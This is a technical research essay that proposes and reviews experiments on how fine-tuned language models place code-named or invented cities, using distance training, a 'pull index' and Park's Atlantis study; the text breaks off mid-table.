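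Unlike the ideal reasoner, a model must also rely on its own knowledge of where the anchor cities are. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) tested how well language models recall where places are, and Qwen 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was off by 326 km on average. If a model misplaced every anchor by that much in a random direction, the typical error in a distance would rise from 119 km to about 260 km. With 500 anchors, the error in the hidden city's position would still be only about 23 km. Inaccurate knowledge of the anchors therefore does not explain the confusion either, unless the errors share a pattern, such as a whole continent shifted in the same direction.

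### How a wrong city can score well

Suppose a model calculates every distance perfectly, but from Istanbul instead of the hidden city. Its answers are wrong by 350 |cos θ| km, which averages 350 × 2/π, or about 220 km. The GPT-3.5 models in the main experiment, trained on famous cities they could often name, had a reported error of 283 km. A model with the wrong city could therefore score better than these models did.

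The score for each run is a median but 220 km is a mean, so the comparison should use the median of 350 |cos θ| instead. That median is 350/√2, or about 247 km, which is still below 283 km.

If a model's answers are based on the wrong point, the same reasoning limits how far that point could be from the true place. The limit is about 1.4 times the model's median error for that place, assuming anchors in all directions and no errors that happen to cancel the displacement. GPT-3.5's median error of 283 km gives a limit of about 400 km, which is far enough to include London when the true place is Paris. GPT-4's median error of 180 km gives about 255 km, which would rule out mistaking Ankara for Istanbul if that median applied to each hidden place separately.

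The published figures don't apply to each place individually, however, because each run's score pools the questions about all five. A run could learn four places well and one very badly and still get a respectable score. For example, if a model put one place on the wrong continent and its 100 errors were the largest of all 500, the median would be the 250th smallest of the other 400 errors. That is moderately larger than the median of those 400 alone, which is about the 200th smallest.

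Real models also make other errors, which can hide the effect of a wrong location. If GPT-3.5's errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 283 km, their standard deviation is about 420 km. Moving the location its answers are based on by 350 km would raise the median error only to about 330 km, because independent errors do not simply add up. Someone looking only at the score could easily mistake this increase for ordinary variation between runs.

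This may also help explain how training could settle on Istanbul. If a model's distances already scatter by several hundred kilometres, moving the location from Istanbul to Ankara improves its predictions only slightly, so the training signal for the move is weak. This is a guess about the Ankara models, because the published scatter comes from models trained on other cities.

Low error on anchor cities outside the training data shows that a model learned roughly which part of the world the code name belongs to, but it cannot show that the model found the right point. This evidence may be enough to support a claim about a country, but it is much too coarse for a claim about a particular town.

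### The wrong name and the right distances

The Ankara report gives a name but no distances, so the models may still have found the right coordinates and failed only at naming the place.

Newer models do make this kind of naming mistake when given the position. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of cities and asked for their names. The models named the exact city in 1% to 23% of cases and the correct country in 59% to 97%. They often substituted a larger city nearby. For example, when given the coordinates of the Nigerian town Emure-Ekiti, GPT-4.1 answered with Akure, a much bigger city about 35 km away. The wrong name cannot mean that the model lacked the correct position, because the prompt contained it.

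The models in that test, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much more recent than GPT-3.5, although newer ones have since replaced them. The result makes the reply more believable but doesn't show that it holds for Ankara. Replacing a town with a city 35 km away is a smaller mistake than replacing a capital of several million people with a city 350 km away. A model may also use coordinates it reads in a prompt differently from a position it learned in fine-tuning.

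Later work has not filled the gap. Wang and colleagues repeated the Locations task on Gemma 3 12B, but they too tested only whether the model could identify the city and answer questions about it.

The missing measurement would not need much data. Each run of the original evaluation already included distance questions about 100 far-away anchor cities for each hidden place. The answers can reveal the implied location because a displaced point makes distances too short in one direction and too long in the opposite one. The absolute errors cannot, because they don't show whether a distance was too short or too long. If the errors are independent and the bearings roughly even, fitting a point to 100 answers would give a position error of about 84 km (420 × 2/√100) even with a scatter of 420 km per answer, which is precise enough to tell Ankara from Istanbul.

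Distant anchors are better for telling the two possible locations apart than asking how far the code name is from Istanbul. GPT-3.5 gave poor answers about short distances even for cities it could name, so a wrong answer about Istanbul could come from that weakness. London, New York and Mumbai are far enough away to avoid this problem. They also lie roughly along the line through Ankara and Istanbul, where the distances to the two possible locations differ most.

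## Fine-tuning on places that have no name

A spot in the open Atlantic has a distance to Istanbul and to Sydney, just as Paris does, but there is no known city there that a model could link to a code name. A researcher can train a model on those distances and then find the point on the globe that best fits its answers. If that point matches the spot, a link to a known city cannot fully explain the answers.

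A search of arXiv found no published run of this test on a pretrained language model, although someone may have posted one on a forum or blog. The closest experiment, in Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), used invented Atlantic cities and small models trained from scratch on map tasks. The test below is a proposal, though other researchers have tried several of its parts.

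### Choosing the places

Mid-ocean points give the clearest contrast. The point at 30°N, 40°W, for example, is about 1,300 km from the nearest land, in the Azores. A few empty-looking points have names, and the test should avoid them. Point Nemo is the place in the South Pacific farthest from land, and mapmakers call the point at 0°N, 0°E Null Island because records with missing coordinates end up there.

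If a model fails on points at sea, the reason might only be that it has learned little about the sea, since nearly all the place names in its training data are on land. Testing points in the Sahara or on the Greenland ice sheet helps to check this. There is little earlier evidence, because the benchmark from Truong and colleagues had no maritime, polar or desert places. The test should also include small towns. Their names are rare in the training data, so they show whether fine-tuning can lead the model to a weakly stored town or only to a bigger one nearby.

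Famous cities are positive controls. If a training set-up can't get a model to recover Tokyo, we can't learn anything from its failure on an ocean point. This is a real risk, since Wang and colleagues found that success on Tokyo depended on which layers they trained.

The most informative places may be points 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 km from one famous city. Perth in Western Australia is suitable because the nearest other city with over a million people, Adelaide, is about 2,100 km away. Perth has open ocean to the west and thinly populated land to the east, so a researcher can choose points in both directions and separate the effect of distance from the effect of being at sea.

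The table shows how much we can learn from each step. The middle column compares the mean squared error on the training distances for two models, one that answers from Perth and one that answers from the true place. The pull index is 0 if the answers fit the true place and 1 if they fit Perth, and the last column gives its standard error.

| Distance from Perth | Training error when answering from Perth (true place = 1) | Standard error of the pull index |
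|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 km | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 200 km | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 400 km | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| 800 km | 24 | 0.03 |

For a place D km from Perth, the middle column is 1 + D²/(2 × 119²), where 119 km is the typical error in a stated distance if the data are as noisy as the original. The last column assumes 500 held-out anchor cities in all directions and independent errors of 420 km per answer, the scatter estimated above for GPT-3.5. The error in the implied location along the line to Perth is then 420 × √(2/500), or about 27 km. Dividing this by D gives the error of the index.

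At 50 km, training barely favors the true place over Perth, and the two would be hard to tell apart from one run. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.17. At 800 km, answering from Perth greatly increases the training loss and is easy to detect afterwards. The 400 km step is the closest to the Ankara mistake.

If the model uses entity retrieval, the index should stay near 1 along the whole series, provided the model can learn the distant places at all. If it uses coordinate placement, the index should stay near 0. A fall from 1 to 0 partway along would suggest a mixture, in which the model treats the code name as a famous city until the given distances are too far from that city's actual distances.

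### Unnamed points and invented cities

A model can be given an unfamiliar place in two ways, which test different things. One is to use a real location that has no name, such as 30°N, 40°W, and call it "Point 50337". The training data doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned, so this tests only whether fine-tuning can attach a code name to a position that has no city.

Placing a fictitious city with an invented name at the same point is more demanding for the model, because the city contradicts training data that describes only water there. The model may also treat the whole thing as fiction. A fictitious city suits a study of how models learn about new entities, including their people and food. But if the model's answers point to the Canary Islands, the cause could be that it has no stored position for the city or that it tends not to place cities in the sea.

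Invented names can also hint at a location. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) describes a test in which a language model estimated a place's coordinates from descriptions and specimen coordinates in the prompt. To stop the model from using what it had learned about the real name, the researchers replaced that name with "Kolombo". This is one letter away from Colombo, the largest city in Sri Lanka, so the replacement may have introduced its own geographic associations. Random digits are less likely to suggest a location.

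### The prompt, the anchors and the runs

The original system prompt says that every ID belongs to a city with a real name, and the code name also contains the word "City". A neutral prompt could say that a company assigns IDs to points on the Earth's surface, which may be on land or at sea. The code names would then begin with "Point". The famous cities need the same wording, because otherwise a difference between Paris and the ocean point could come from the prompt. Training on a few ocean points with the original prompt would also be worthwhile, to measure how strongly calling them cities shifts the implied location towards a real city.

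The training data should contain only distances. Half of the original documents state directions, so a correct direction from those models isn't evidence of transfer to a new kind of question. If the new documents leave directions out, questions about direction can test for that transfer. Using 1,000 anchor cities per place instead of 500 would keep the number of documents about the same.

Anchors should lie on all sides of the hidden place. Suppose a model overstates every distance by 3%, which is 240 km for anchors 8,000 km away. If the anchors all lie to the north, the implied location moves 240 km south, but if they surround the place, the errors largely cancel. Drawing equal numbers of anchors from eight compass sectors would help, though the nearest city in a sector may be very far away. Santiago, for instance, falls in Perth's southern sector, because the shortest route there from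 Perth starts almost due south and crosses Antarctica.

The anchors should also cover all distances, because GPT-3.5 was inaccurate on short distances after training on none. In the graded series, however, Perth and its suburbs must not be anchors, because a document that puts the code name 50 km from Perth would almost link the two by itself. For points with no city nearby, the researcher can add documents about pairs of named cities a few hundred kilometres apart, so that training still includes short distances.

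Training on one hidden place per run is simple, but the model could fit the data by changing its answers to every distance question, whatever code name the question contains. Training on several places in one run forces the model to tie each location to its own code name. The places should be far apart, because the model might confuse two steps of the Perth series in the same run. In either case, the researcher should also ask the distance questions about a code name that never appeared in training, to see where the model puts an unknown place by default.

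Perth and its ten neighbours would need eleven training sets, each with room for four distant places as well. With five seeds for each set, the experiment takes 55 runs. A seed here means a new random starting point with new code names, anchors and document order. The results should list the pull index of every run, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every model's answer was halfway to Perth or that half of the models linked the code name to Perth and the rest did not.

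### Which model, and how well it could possibly do

Suitable open-weight models exist that are small enough to make dozens of fine-tuning runs practical. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They trained the models on Airbnb listings, so the results provide little evidence about distances between continents.

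The choice should depend on how well a model knows where places are. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. The best, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, clearly reduced accuracy. When they read coordinates from the activations instead, models with 70 billion or more parameters at 4 bits were no better than models with 7 or 14 billion at 16 bits.

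They also found that most of the larger models gave better coordinates before their makers trained them to follow instructions. A base model would need the distance facts as plain sentences instead of chat messages. That comparison used models from early 2025 or before, so the check is worth repeating on newer ones.

*Coordinates from Context* trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B for one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of four. These settings are a starting point, and the famous-city controls will show whether they work for distance facts.

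Before any fine-tuning, the model should answer the same distance questions about named cities. If its answers for the real Perth imply a location 60 km from Perth, we can't reasonably expect a fine-tuned model to place a code name more precisely than that.

Nameless points need a separate ceiling because a model may recall the distance from Perth to Mumbai from text it has read, but it has to compute the distance from an ocean point to Mumbai. The researcher can measure this ceiling by putting the point's coordinates in the prompt and asking for distances without written reasoning. Truong and colleagues found that some models excelled at computing distances from coordinates while others failed entirely. If the model fails this test before fine-tuning, poor distances after fine-tuning would not be evidence against coordinate placement, since the model may have learned the position but be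 unable to compute distances from it.

Both measurements should be repeated after training. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on geographic tasks, its overall score on calculations rose 4.3 percentage points, but its score on bearings fell 12.3 points. A fine-tuned model that gives bad bearings for the code name may now give bad bearings for Paris too.

### From answers to an implied location

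Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser had already used a model's distance answers to locate places in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023). They asked LLaMA 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, for the distances between 93 American cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the gaps between them match the stated distances, and fitted the arrangement to the real map. The cities were 347 km from their true positions on average.

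The same method was off by 190 km even with the true distances, probably because it forces a curved surface onto a flat plane. In the test proposed here, the positions of the anchors are known and only the hidden place has to move, so the fit can take place on the globe. If ŷᵢ is the model's answer for held-out anchor i at position aᵢ, the implied location is the point x that minimises

Σᵢ (d(x, aᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²

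The search should start from points all over the globe, so that it doesn't favour the true place or the famous city. A few very wrong answers, such as a figure in miles labelled as kilometres, can move the result a long way. Repeating the fit with absolute errors instead of squared errors shows whether that has happened.

To get the pull index, draw a small map centred on the true place, with distances east and north in kilometres. Let m be the arrow from the true place to the implied location and f the arrow from the true place to the famous city. Then

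pull index = (m · f) / (f · f)

This is the part of the displacement that points towards the famous city, as a fraction of the way there. It is negative if the implied location has moved away from the city, and greater than 1 if it has gone past the city. The sideways part of m also needs reporting. An implied location 300 km off the line to Perth is wrong, but a link to Perth does not explain the error.

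In an example with invented numbers, the hidden place is 400 km west of Perth, so f is 400 km east and 0 km north. The model answers for four held-out anchors, one in each direction.

| Anchor (invented) | True distance | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5,000 km | 5,020 km | +20 km |
| East | 3,000 km | 2,910 km | −90 km |
| South | 9,000 km | 9,080 km | +80 km |
| West | 8,000 km | 8,150 km | +150 km |

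The answers put the eastern anchor too close and the western one too far away, so the implied location lies east of the true place. With anchors exactly to the north, south, east and west, it is (150 − (−90))/2 = 120 km too far east and (80 − 20)/2 = 30 km too far north. The distances in the answers are also 40 km too long on average, but this cancels in the subtraction.

The pull index is (120 × 400)/(400 × 400), or 0.3, with a sideways error of 30 km. Four anchors are far too few for a real test. With 500 anchors and the scatter assumed earlier, the standard error would be 0.07, so an index of 0.3 would be clearly different from both 0 and 1. If this invented model also named the place as Perth every time, that answer would not match its distances, so we could tell that it was not simply treating the code name as another word for Perth.

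### Questions that need a position but no name

A model that has worked out the code name's location should be able to use it to answer questions about more than distances. For the points west of Perth, the answers to several questions depend on whether the model uses the true location or the city's.

Hong Kong is at about 114°E and Perth at 116°E. The points 200 km or more west of Perth are also west of Hong Kong, so asking whether the code name lies east or west of Hong Kong distinguishes them from Perth. Asking about the time zone works only for points farther out. Ships at sea can set their clocks by longitude, in bands 15 degrees wide, and Perth's band ends about 320 km west of the city. At 400 and 800 km, the right answer is seven hours ahead of Greenwich instead of Perth's eight.

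The simplest question is whether the point is on land or at sea. Asking for the nearest coast is harder, and it is more useful in the middle of an ocean, where several coasts are plausible. For a point just off Perth, a model that had only linked the point to the city would also give the right coast.

The most direct question is to ask for a place's latitude and longitude, which a model can give without having a name for the place. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to turn written descriptions into coordinates. In New York, about 85% of its answers were within 10 km of the correct location. The researchers concluded that the model combined several place names with directions and distances, rather than just matching one name. However, all the clues were in the prompt, and removing the explicit distances lowered accuracy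 only slightly. The result shows that a small model can give coordinates for a described place, but not that it can learn where such a place is from separate training documents.

Decoupes and Guille found that some Mistral and Llama models could not produce negative longitudes, so the models placed towns in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian. The same mistake would move a point at 30°N, 40°W to northern Saudi Arabia. Asking for "degrees west" in words avoids the minus sign.

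### How the results could mislead

A model may answer a question such as "What city is Point 50337?" with the name of a city, whatever it has learned. Bhandari and colleagues saw the effect of pressing a model for an answer when they asked for the coordinates of cities. With one wording, LLaMA 7B gave usable coordinates for only 10% of the cities, with a mean error of 521 km. With three worked examples in the prompt, it answered for 99%, but the mean error rose to 1,469 km. They suggest that the examples almost forced the model to guess.

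Supplying a possible answer makes the problem worse. In *GeoContext* (2026), models were asked to locate photographs using prompts that included an inaccurate location hint. When the image contained few clues and the hint was up to 3 km off, the median error equaled the hint's error, as it would if the models mostly repeated the hint. A multiple-choice question that lists Perth is a hint of this kind. Naming questions should therefore allow the answer that no city is there, and they should be asked in a separate conversation from the distance questions.

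Even if the model answers "Perth" freely and sincerely, the name may only be an approximation. A person asked to name a point 100 km off the coast would probably mention Perth too. The pull index helps because it ignores the name, but it can't rule out that the model has stored something like "a long way west of Perth", which would give the right distances while still relying on the city. This is less likely for mid-ocean points, where no single city is the obvious reference.

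Weak knowledge of the anchors can also look like a pull if the model misplaces them in the same direction, for instance by putting all of East Asia too far west. Named cities in the same region should then show the same shift, so the researcher can compare the code name with them before attributing the shift to Perth. It is better to leave out anchors that the model places badly before fine-tuning.

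Distance lookup is the hardest case to interpret, because a model that copies or interpolates from nearby anchors can also have a pull index close to 0.

Leaving a whole continent out of the training data shows whether a model is simply copying the distance for a nearby city. Suppose the hidden place is at 30°N, 40°W and the training data include no South American cities. Buenos Aires is about 7,440 km from the hidden place. The nearest remaining anchor to Buenos Aires might be Port of Spain in Trinidad, which is only 3,100 km from the hidden place, so copying its distance would give an answer more than 4,300 km too short. Chu and colleagues also withheld whole regions and compared their models with a method that reused the nearest training descriptions. Giving the location as text worked best at places from the training data, but a continuous numerical encoding worked better in the withheld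 regions, so good answers close to the training data are a poor guide to answers there.

A smoother kind of interpolation could pass even this test. In the equation u · x = cos(d/R), the cosine of the distance is a weighted sum of the anchor's three coordinates. If the model already represents where the anchors are, it could learn the three weights for a code name during fine-tuning and then give correct distances to every city on Earth, including those on a missing continent. But those weights are the coordinates of the hidden place, so distances alone can't show whether the model has learned such a formula or a position on a map.

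The difference would appear only when another question needs the same information. If the model can also give the ocean point's bearing, time zone and longitude, then it can combine what it learned with its other geographical knowledge. If it gives excellent distances but fails these other questions, while still answering them correctly for named cities and for points whose coordinates are in the prompt, then fine-tuning has probably taught it little more than a way to produce distances.

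## Adding invented cities to a model trained only on map tasks

Park taught small models about cities that do not exist and found that the models gave accurate distances but failed on other kinds of question. The models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they were trained only on geometry questions about a world of numbered cities, with no ordinary text. Park therefore knew exactly what was in the training data and where each city belonged.

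### A world of numbered cities

The world consists of the 5,075 cities in GeoNames with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city has a random ID between 0 and 9999, and the models never receive a city's name or coordinates. The training data comes from seven tasks.

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | A whole number |
| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | A whole number |
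| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | One of eight directions |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | True or false |
| Perimeter | How long is the path around a list of cities? | A whole number |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | True or false |

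Each row of training data is a short string such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which the model reads one character at a time. The model has six layers and uses 128 numbers to represent each character at each layer. It has about 1.6 million weights, several thousand times fewer than Gemma 3 12B.

Park trained one model on all seven tasks and analysed its activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the cities along the leading directions gave a recognisable map of the world, although the model was never trained to produce one. In *When do neural networks learn world models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved that training on several tasks can recover the hidden variables behind the data if the model favours simple functions. This makes the map less surprising but does not fully explain it, because their analysis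 uses true-or-false variables and the result depends on the model's architecture.

### Measuring whether two models have the same map

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. Distance training produced thread-like shapes, angle training a surface, and compass training separate clusters. A linear probe could still read coordinates from the activations of these models, including the one trained only on distances. The exception was the crossing model, which never learned its task when trained on it alone. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a shorter account of this half of the work, training on more tasks makes the coordinates larger relative to everything else in the activations until they dominate.

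To compare the arrangements, Park used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row per city that holds the first model's activations, and let Y be the same table for the second model. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ have one entry for each pair of cities, which is large when the model represents the two cities in a similar way. After subtracting averages so that every row and column of K and L sums to zero,

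CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose one model places three cities, A, B and C, on a line at −1, 0 and 1. A second model that places them at −10, 0 and 10 in some other direction has a CKA of 1 with the first, because scale and direction don't affect CKA. A third model swaps B and C, placing A at −1, B at 1 and C at 0, and its CKA with the first is only 0.25.

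CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance models were the least similar to the rest. (Crossing scored near zero because it had failed to train.) When each model was trained on two tasks, every score in Park's comparison was above 0.84, and even models that shared no task averaged about 0.85.

Park calls a task divergent if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on the other tasks. Distance is the only example. The definition has no fixed cutoff, and one example cannot show that low CKA causes a task to behave as distance did in the next experiment.

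### What Atlantis cities were good for

Park then added Atlantis, 100 invented cities scattered around 35°N, 35°W, roughly 600 km from the Azores. The seven-task model had learned nothing about them. Each fine-tuning run used 100,000 rows of one task, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park also mixed in 20,000 rows of the original data to limit forgetting, and 256 rows per task without Atlantis cities to keep the model answering all seven kinds of question.

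The tasks have different units, so Park converted each result to a score. A score of 0 means the model does no better on Atlantis than before fine-tuning, and 1 means it does as well as on ordinary cities. The scale is logarithmic for numerical answers. For example, if the Atlantis error was 1,000 before fine-tuning and the error on ordinary cities is 10, an Atlantis error of 100 after fine-tuning gives a score of 0.5.

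Fine-tuning on distances let the model use the Atlantis cities only for distance questions, while fine-tuning on angles improved its answers to Atlantis questions across all the tasks.

Missing information cannot explain the difference. Each Atlantis city appeared in about 1,000 distance rows, whose only error came from rounding to a tenth of a degree. The coordinates are also whole numbers of tenths of a degree. An ideal reasoner could therefore recover every position exactly and use the positions to answer any question about angles or directions.

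The correct distances do not prove that the model worked out positions, either. If Park drew the test questions at random, most pairs were new to the model, because 100,000 rows can cover at most a fifth of the roughly 512,000 pairs that include an Atlantis city. But each Atlantis city had a thousand stated distances, about one for every five cities in the world, so distance lookup could still do well on this test.

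Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well on every test as the better of its two tasks alone. Every pair that fell clearly short of this included distance. Adding correct distances to data that would have taught the model about Atlantis made it worse at using Atlantis. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because each run made the usual 30 passes through 100,000 rows of both tasks. A model with about four times as many weights had the same problem.

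These results also partly matched the earlier CKA scores. Fine-tuning on one task tended to help more with another if models trained separately on the two tasks had arranged the cities similarly. This is odd, because the fine-tuned model had learned all the tasks together and seemed to have one map for all of them.

### Where the new cities went

Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the Atlantis cities. In models fine-tuned on two tasks other than distance, the probe placed them fairly close to their true positions. When distance was one of the two tasks, the errors were nearly ten times as large.

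The trouble could have come from Atlantis's location, since no ordinary city lies anywhere near it. To check this, Park trained another model with Atlantis in the data from the start. The probe placed that model's Atlantis cities as accurately as any others. A model of this kind can therefore represent cities in the middle of the Atlantic, and the trouble comes from adding them later with distance data.

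According to Park, fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in a hidden space, a part of the activations that a divergent task uses but that PCA and probes do not reveal. The model uses one shared map to answer questions about ordinary cities, but the weight changes that correct a distance need not involve that map. If some other change reduces the error faster, training will make that change and leave the map as it was.

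This is plausible, but "hidden space" is so far only a label for the probe's failure to find anything. The model may have a second position for each Atlantis city that only the distance calculation uses, or it may store something closer to a list of distances. When Park included Atlantis cities in fitting the probe, the successful and unsuccessful models looked similar in two-dimensional plots and differed clearly only in three dimensions. That could mean the unsuccessful model had positions for Atlantis in some other direction. The evidence is weak, though, because a probe with 256 numbers per city can fit 100 extra cities even if the model has no real positions for them.

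Park describes the findings as correlational and does not claim that raising a task's CKA would make fine-tuning on it work better. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, a shorter version, says only that "probing suggests" separate storage. But in the plain-language summary on the ICML conference page, Park writes that the model puts new cities where it "can't actually use them", although the distance-trained model did use them for distances.

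A model can have a good map of known places and give correct distances for a new place without having the new place on that map. This matters for anyone testing a code name, because the implied location and the pull index would not reveal the problem.

### How much depends on the pretrained model

The Atlantis experiment gives little idea of how much the result would vary between models. Park averaged the main results over four seeds but describes a single seven-task model as the starting point, so all four runs may have fine-tuned the same model. The wider model provides a second starting point.

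A model's random starting weights and the order of its training data could matter a lot for how it generalizes after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on almost the same set of tasks and cities, changing only these two factors. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the signed angle between two line segments. The fine-tuning questions used four cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

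Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though the models' final training losses were within 5% of each other. For 216 of the models, accuracy was no higher than 0.205, which the researchers count as no generalisation. But most models did well on new questions of the kind they were trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89. When the team fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different seeds each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for about 90% of the variation in results.

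Yang and Park also tested whether the map causes the difference. They added each city's true coordinates to a model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. This is stronger evidence than the CKA correlations because the researchers changed the map and saw the effect on fine-tuning. But the experiment tested a new task on cities already in the model's training, so it does not show why fine-tuning on distances fails to add new cities.

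Another of their experiments is closer to the Atlantis case. They trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so each model ended up with two separate maps. Fine-tuning on all seven tasks, with questions across the two groups, blurred the maps into each other without properly joining them. None of 25 runs reached the threshold for generalisation. However, distance was one of the seven tasks, so angle and compass data alone might have done better.

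Park is an author of both papers, and the second uses much the same code and world, so it is not an independent replication. Its pretraining data also differ in a way that might affect how the model handles new places. Half of the examples give the coordinates of made-up points and then ask about those points, so the model gets practice at using new places, which Park's original models did not get.

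### Comparing Atlantis with Locations

Unlike the distance-trained Atlantis model, the Locations models could answer questions about more than distances. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

| | Atlantis, one task | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 1.6 million weights, trained only on map tasks | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, trained on general text |
| New places | 100 invented cities in the ocean | Five famous cities under code names |
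| Training facts per place | About 1,000 rows of a single task | 5,045 documents, about half of them directions |
| Distances | On a flat map, rounded | On the globe, with up to 200 km of noise |
| Old data mixed in | 20,000 rows, plus 256 per task | None |
| Weight updates in fine-tuning | About 28,500 | About 790 |

The directions are one possible explanation. Among Park's runs, the one that paired distance with compass is closest to Locations, and pairs that included distance generally did worse than the better of their two tasks alone. If the same holds for large language models, the direction documents may account for much of the Locations result, and the distances may even have made it worse. Training the Locations models on directions alone would test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

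The other obvious difference is that Park's Atlantis cities lie where there was no city before, and the model knows nothing about them except their positions. A link to a stored city could have given the right answers in Locations, but not for Atlantis. We would expect this contrast if distance training can easily link a code name to a known city but rarely adds a new point to the map. I think this is only weak evidence for entity retrieval in the Paris case, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

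The two experiments define distance differently. Park treats longitude and latitude as positions on a flat map that does not wrap around, so San Francisco is about 1.8 times as far from Tokyo as Lisbon is. On the globe, San Francisco is nearer, at about 8,300 km against 11,100 km. Park started with spherical coordinates and switched to the flat map because it makes coordinates easier to read with a linear probe. The paper does not report whether distance is also a divergent task on a sphere.

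How a model tokenizes the IDs may also matter. In Park's early experiments, tokenization details changed the results qualitatively. Cities whose IDs began with a zero formed their own clusters in the activations, probably because ordinary numbers never start with zero, and Park left those cities out of the analysis. A language model splits text into longer tokens, so it may not have this problem, but a researcher using code names such as "Point 50337" should still avoid leading zeros and check that the digits alone don't affect the answers.

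The effect of model size is harder to judge. Larger models can learn maps from task data. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), researchers trained GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, on random walks through Manhattan and could then identify nearly every street intersection from its activations. But the model grouped intersections mainly by which moves were legal there, and only weakly by how close they were. Even a larger model may therefore learn a map that works for its task but is organised around something other than position.

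Some evidence from pretrained language models also suggests that fine-tuning builds on knowledge a linear probe can read. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a known relation, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random label, so that every European place might get "crab". They trained the model on some of the places, then checked whether it gave the right label for others, such as "crab" for Munich. The more accurately a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning, the better the new labels generalised, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were, and the size of the relation.

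This gives some support to the idea that a language model's map affects what it learns in fine-tuning. But Munich was already in the model, and the training only attached a new fact to it. Park's problem was adding a new place to the model, and Mehri and Schütze's results do not show whether that would work any better in a larger model.

Park's findings suggest a change to the test with nameless places. Training on distances alone leaves directions free for testing, but it may also be the training most likely to bypass the map. If a model fails the questions about direction and longitude, the type of training data might be the reason, rather than an inability to place a new point. Some runs should therefore train on directions alone and test distances. If those runs succeed where the distance-only runs fail, the model can put a nameless place on its map, and distances are a poor way to teach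 it where that place is.

Small models take little compute to train, and they could also help to separate linking from placing. A researcher could give an existing city in Park's world a second ID, fine-tune the model on distances from that ID, and then ask the other six kinds of question about it. If the answers are right for the second ID but wrong for Atlantis, distance training can link a new label to a stored city but cannot add a new place. The researcher could also move the new ID away from the city in steps, as in the Perth series, to test how close a stored city has to be for the model to link the ID to it.

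## Training on distances that contradict each other

In all the datasets so far, including Park's, one point on a map fitted all of a code name's distances, apart from noise or rounding. A researcher can also write distances that no single point fits. A model using distance lookup can still reproduce these distances, but a model that gives the code name a single location must get some of them wrong. Its errors depend on whether that location is a known city or a free point.

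A brief search found several studies of training on inconsistent facts, but none in which the facts were distances. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, on distances and bearings between 1,024 invented places on a square map 100 km wide. After training on 80% of the pairs, its distance estimates for the other pairs were off by 0.11% on average. Their data were consistent, but the model is small enough that training it on contradictory versions would take little compute. The designs below are proposals.

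### Checking that no place fits

Each anchor city with unit vector uᵢ and stated distance dᵢ gives the linear equation uᵢ · x = cos(dᵢ/R). With more than three anchors there are more equations than unknowns, so we look for the x that fits them best. If the rows of U are the anchors' vectors and c lists the cosines, the least-squares solution is

x = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀc

Distances from a real place pass two checks. The solution has length 1, so it lies on the Earth's surface, and the residuals (the differences between the stated distances and the distances calculated from the fitted point) are no larger than the noise.

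The equations for distances to three anchors that don't share a great circle always have an exact solution x, so a contradiction shows up only as x having a length other than 1. For example, increasing the distances from Paris to New York, Tokyo and Sydney by 10% gives x = (0.900, 0.121, 0.665), which has length 1.13. That puts the hidden place about 800 km above north-eastern Algeria.

The table shows approximate results for 500 anchors spread evenly over the globe, with the same noise as the original data.

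| Distances in the training data | Length of x | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|
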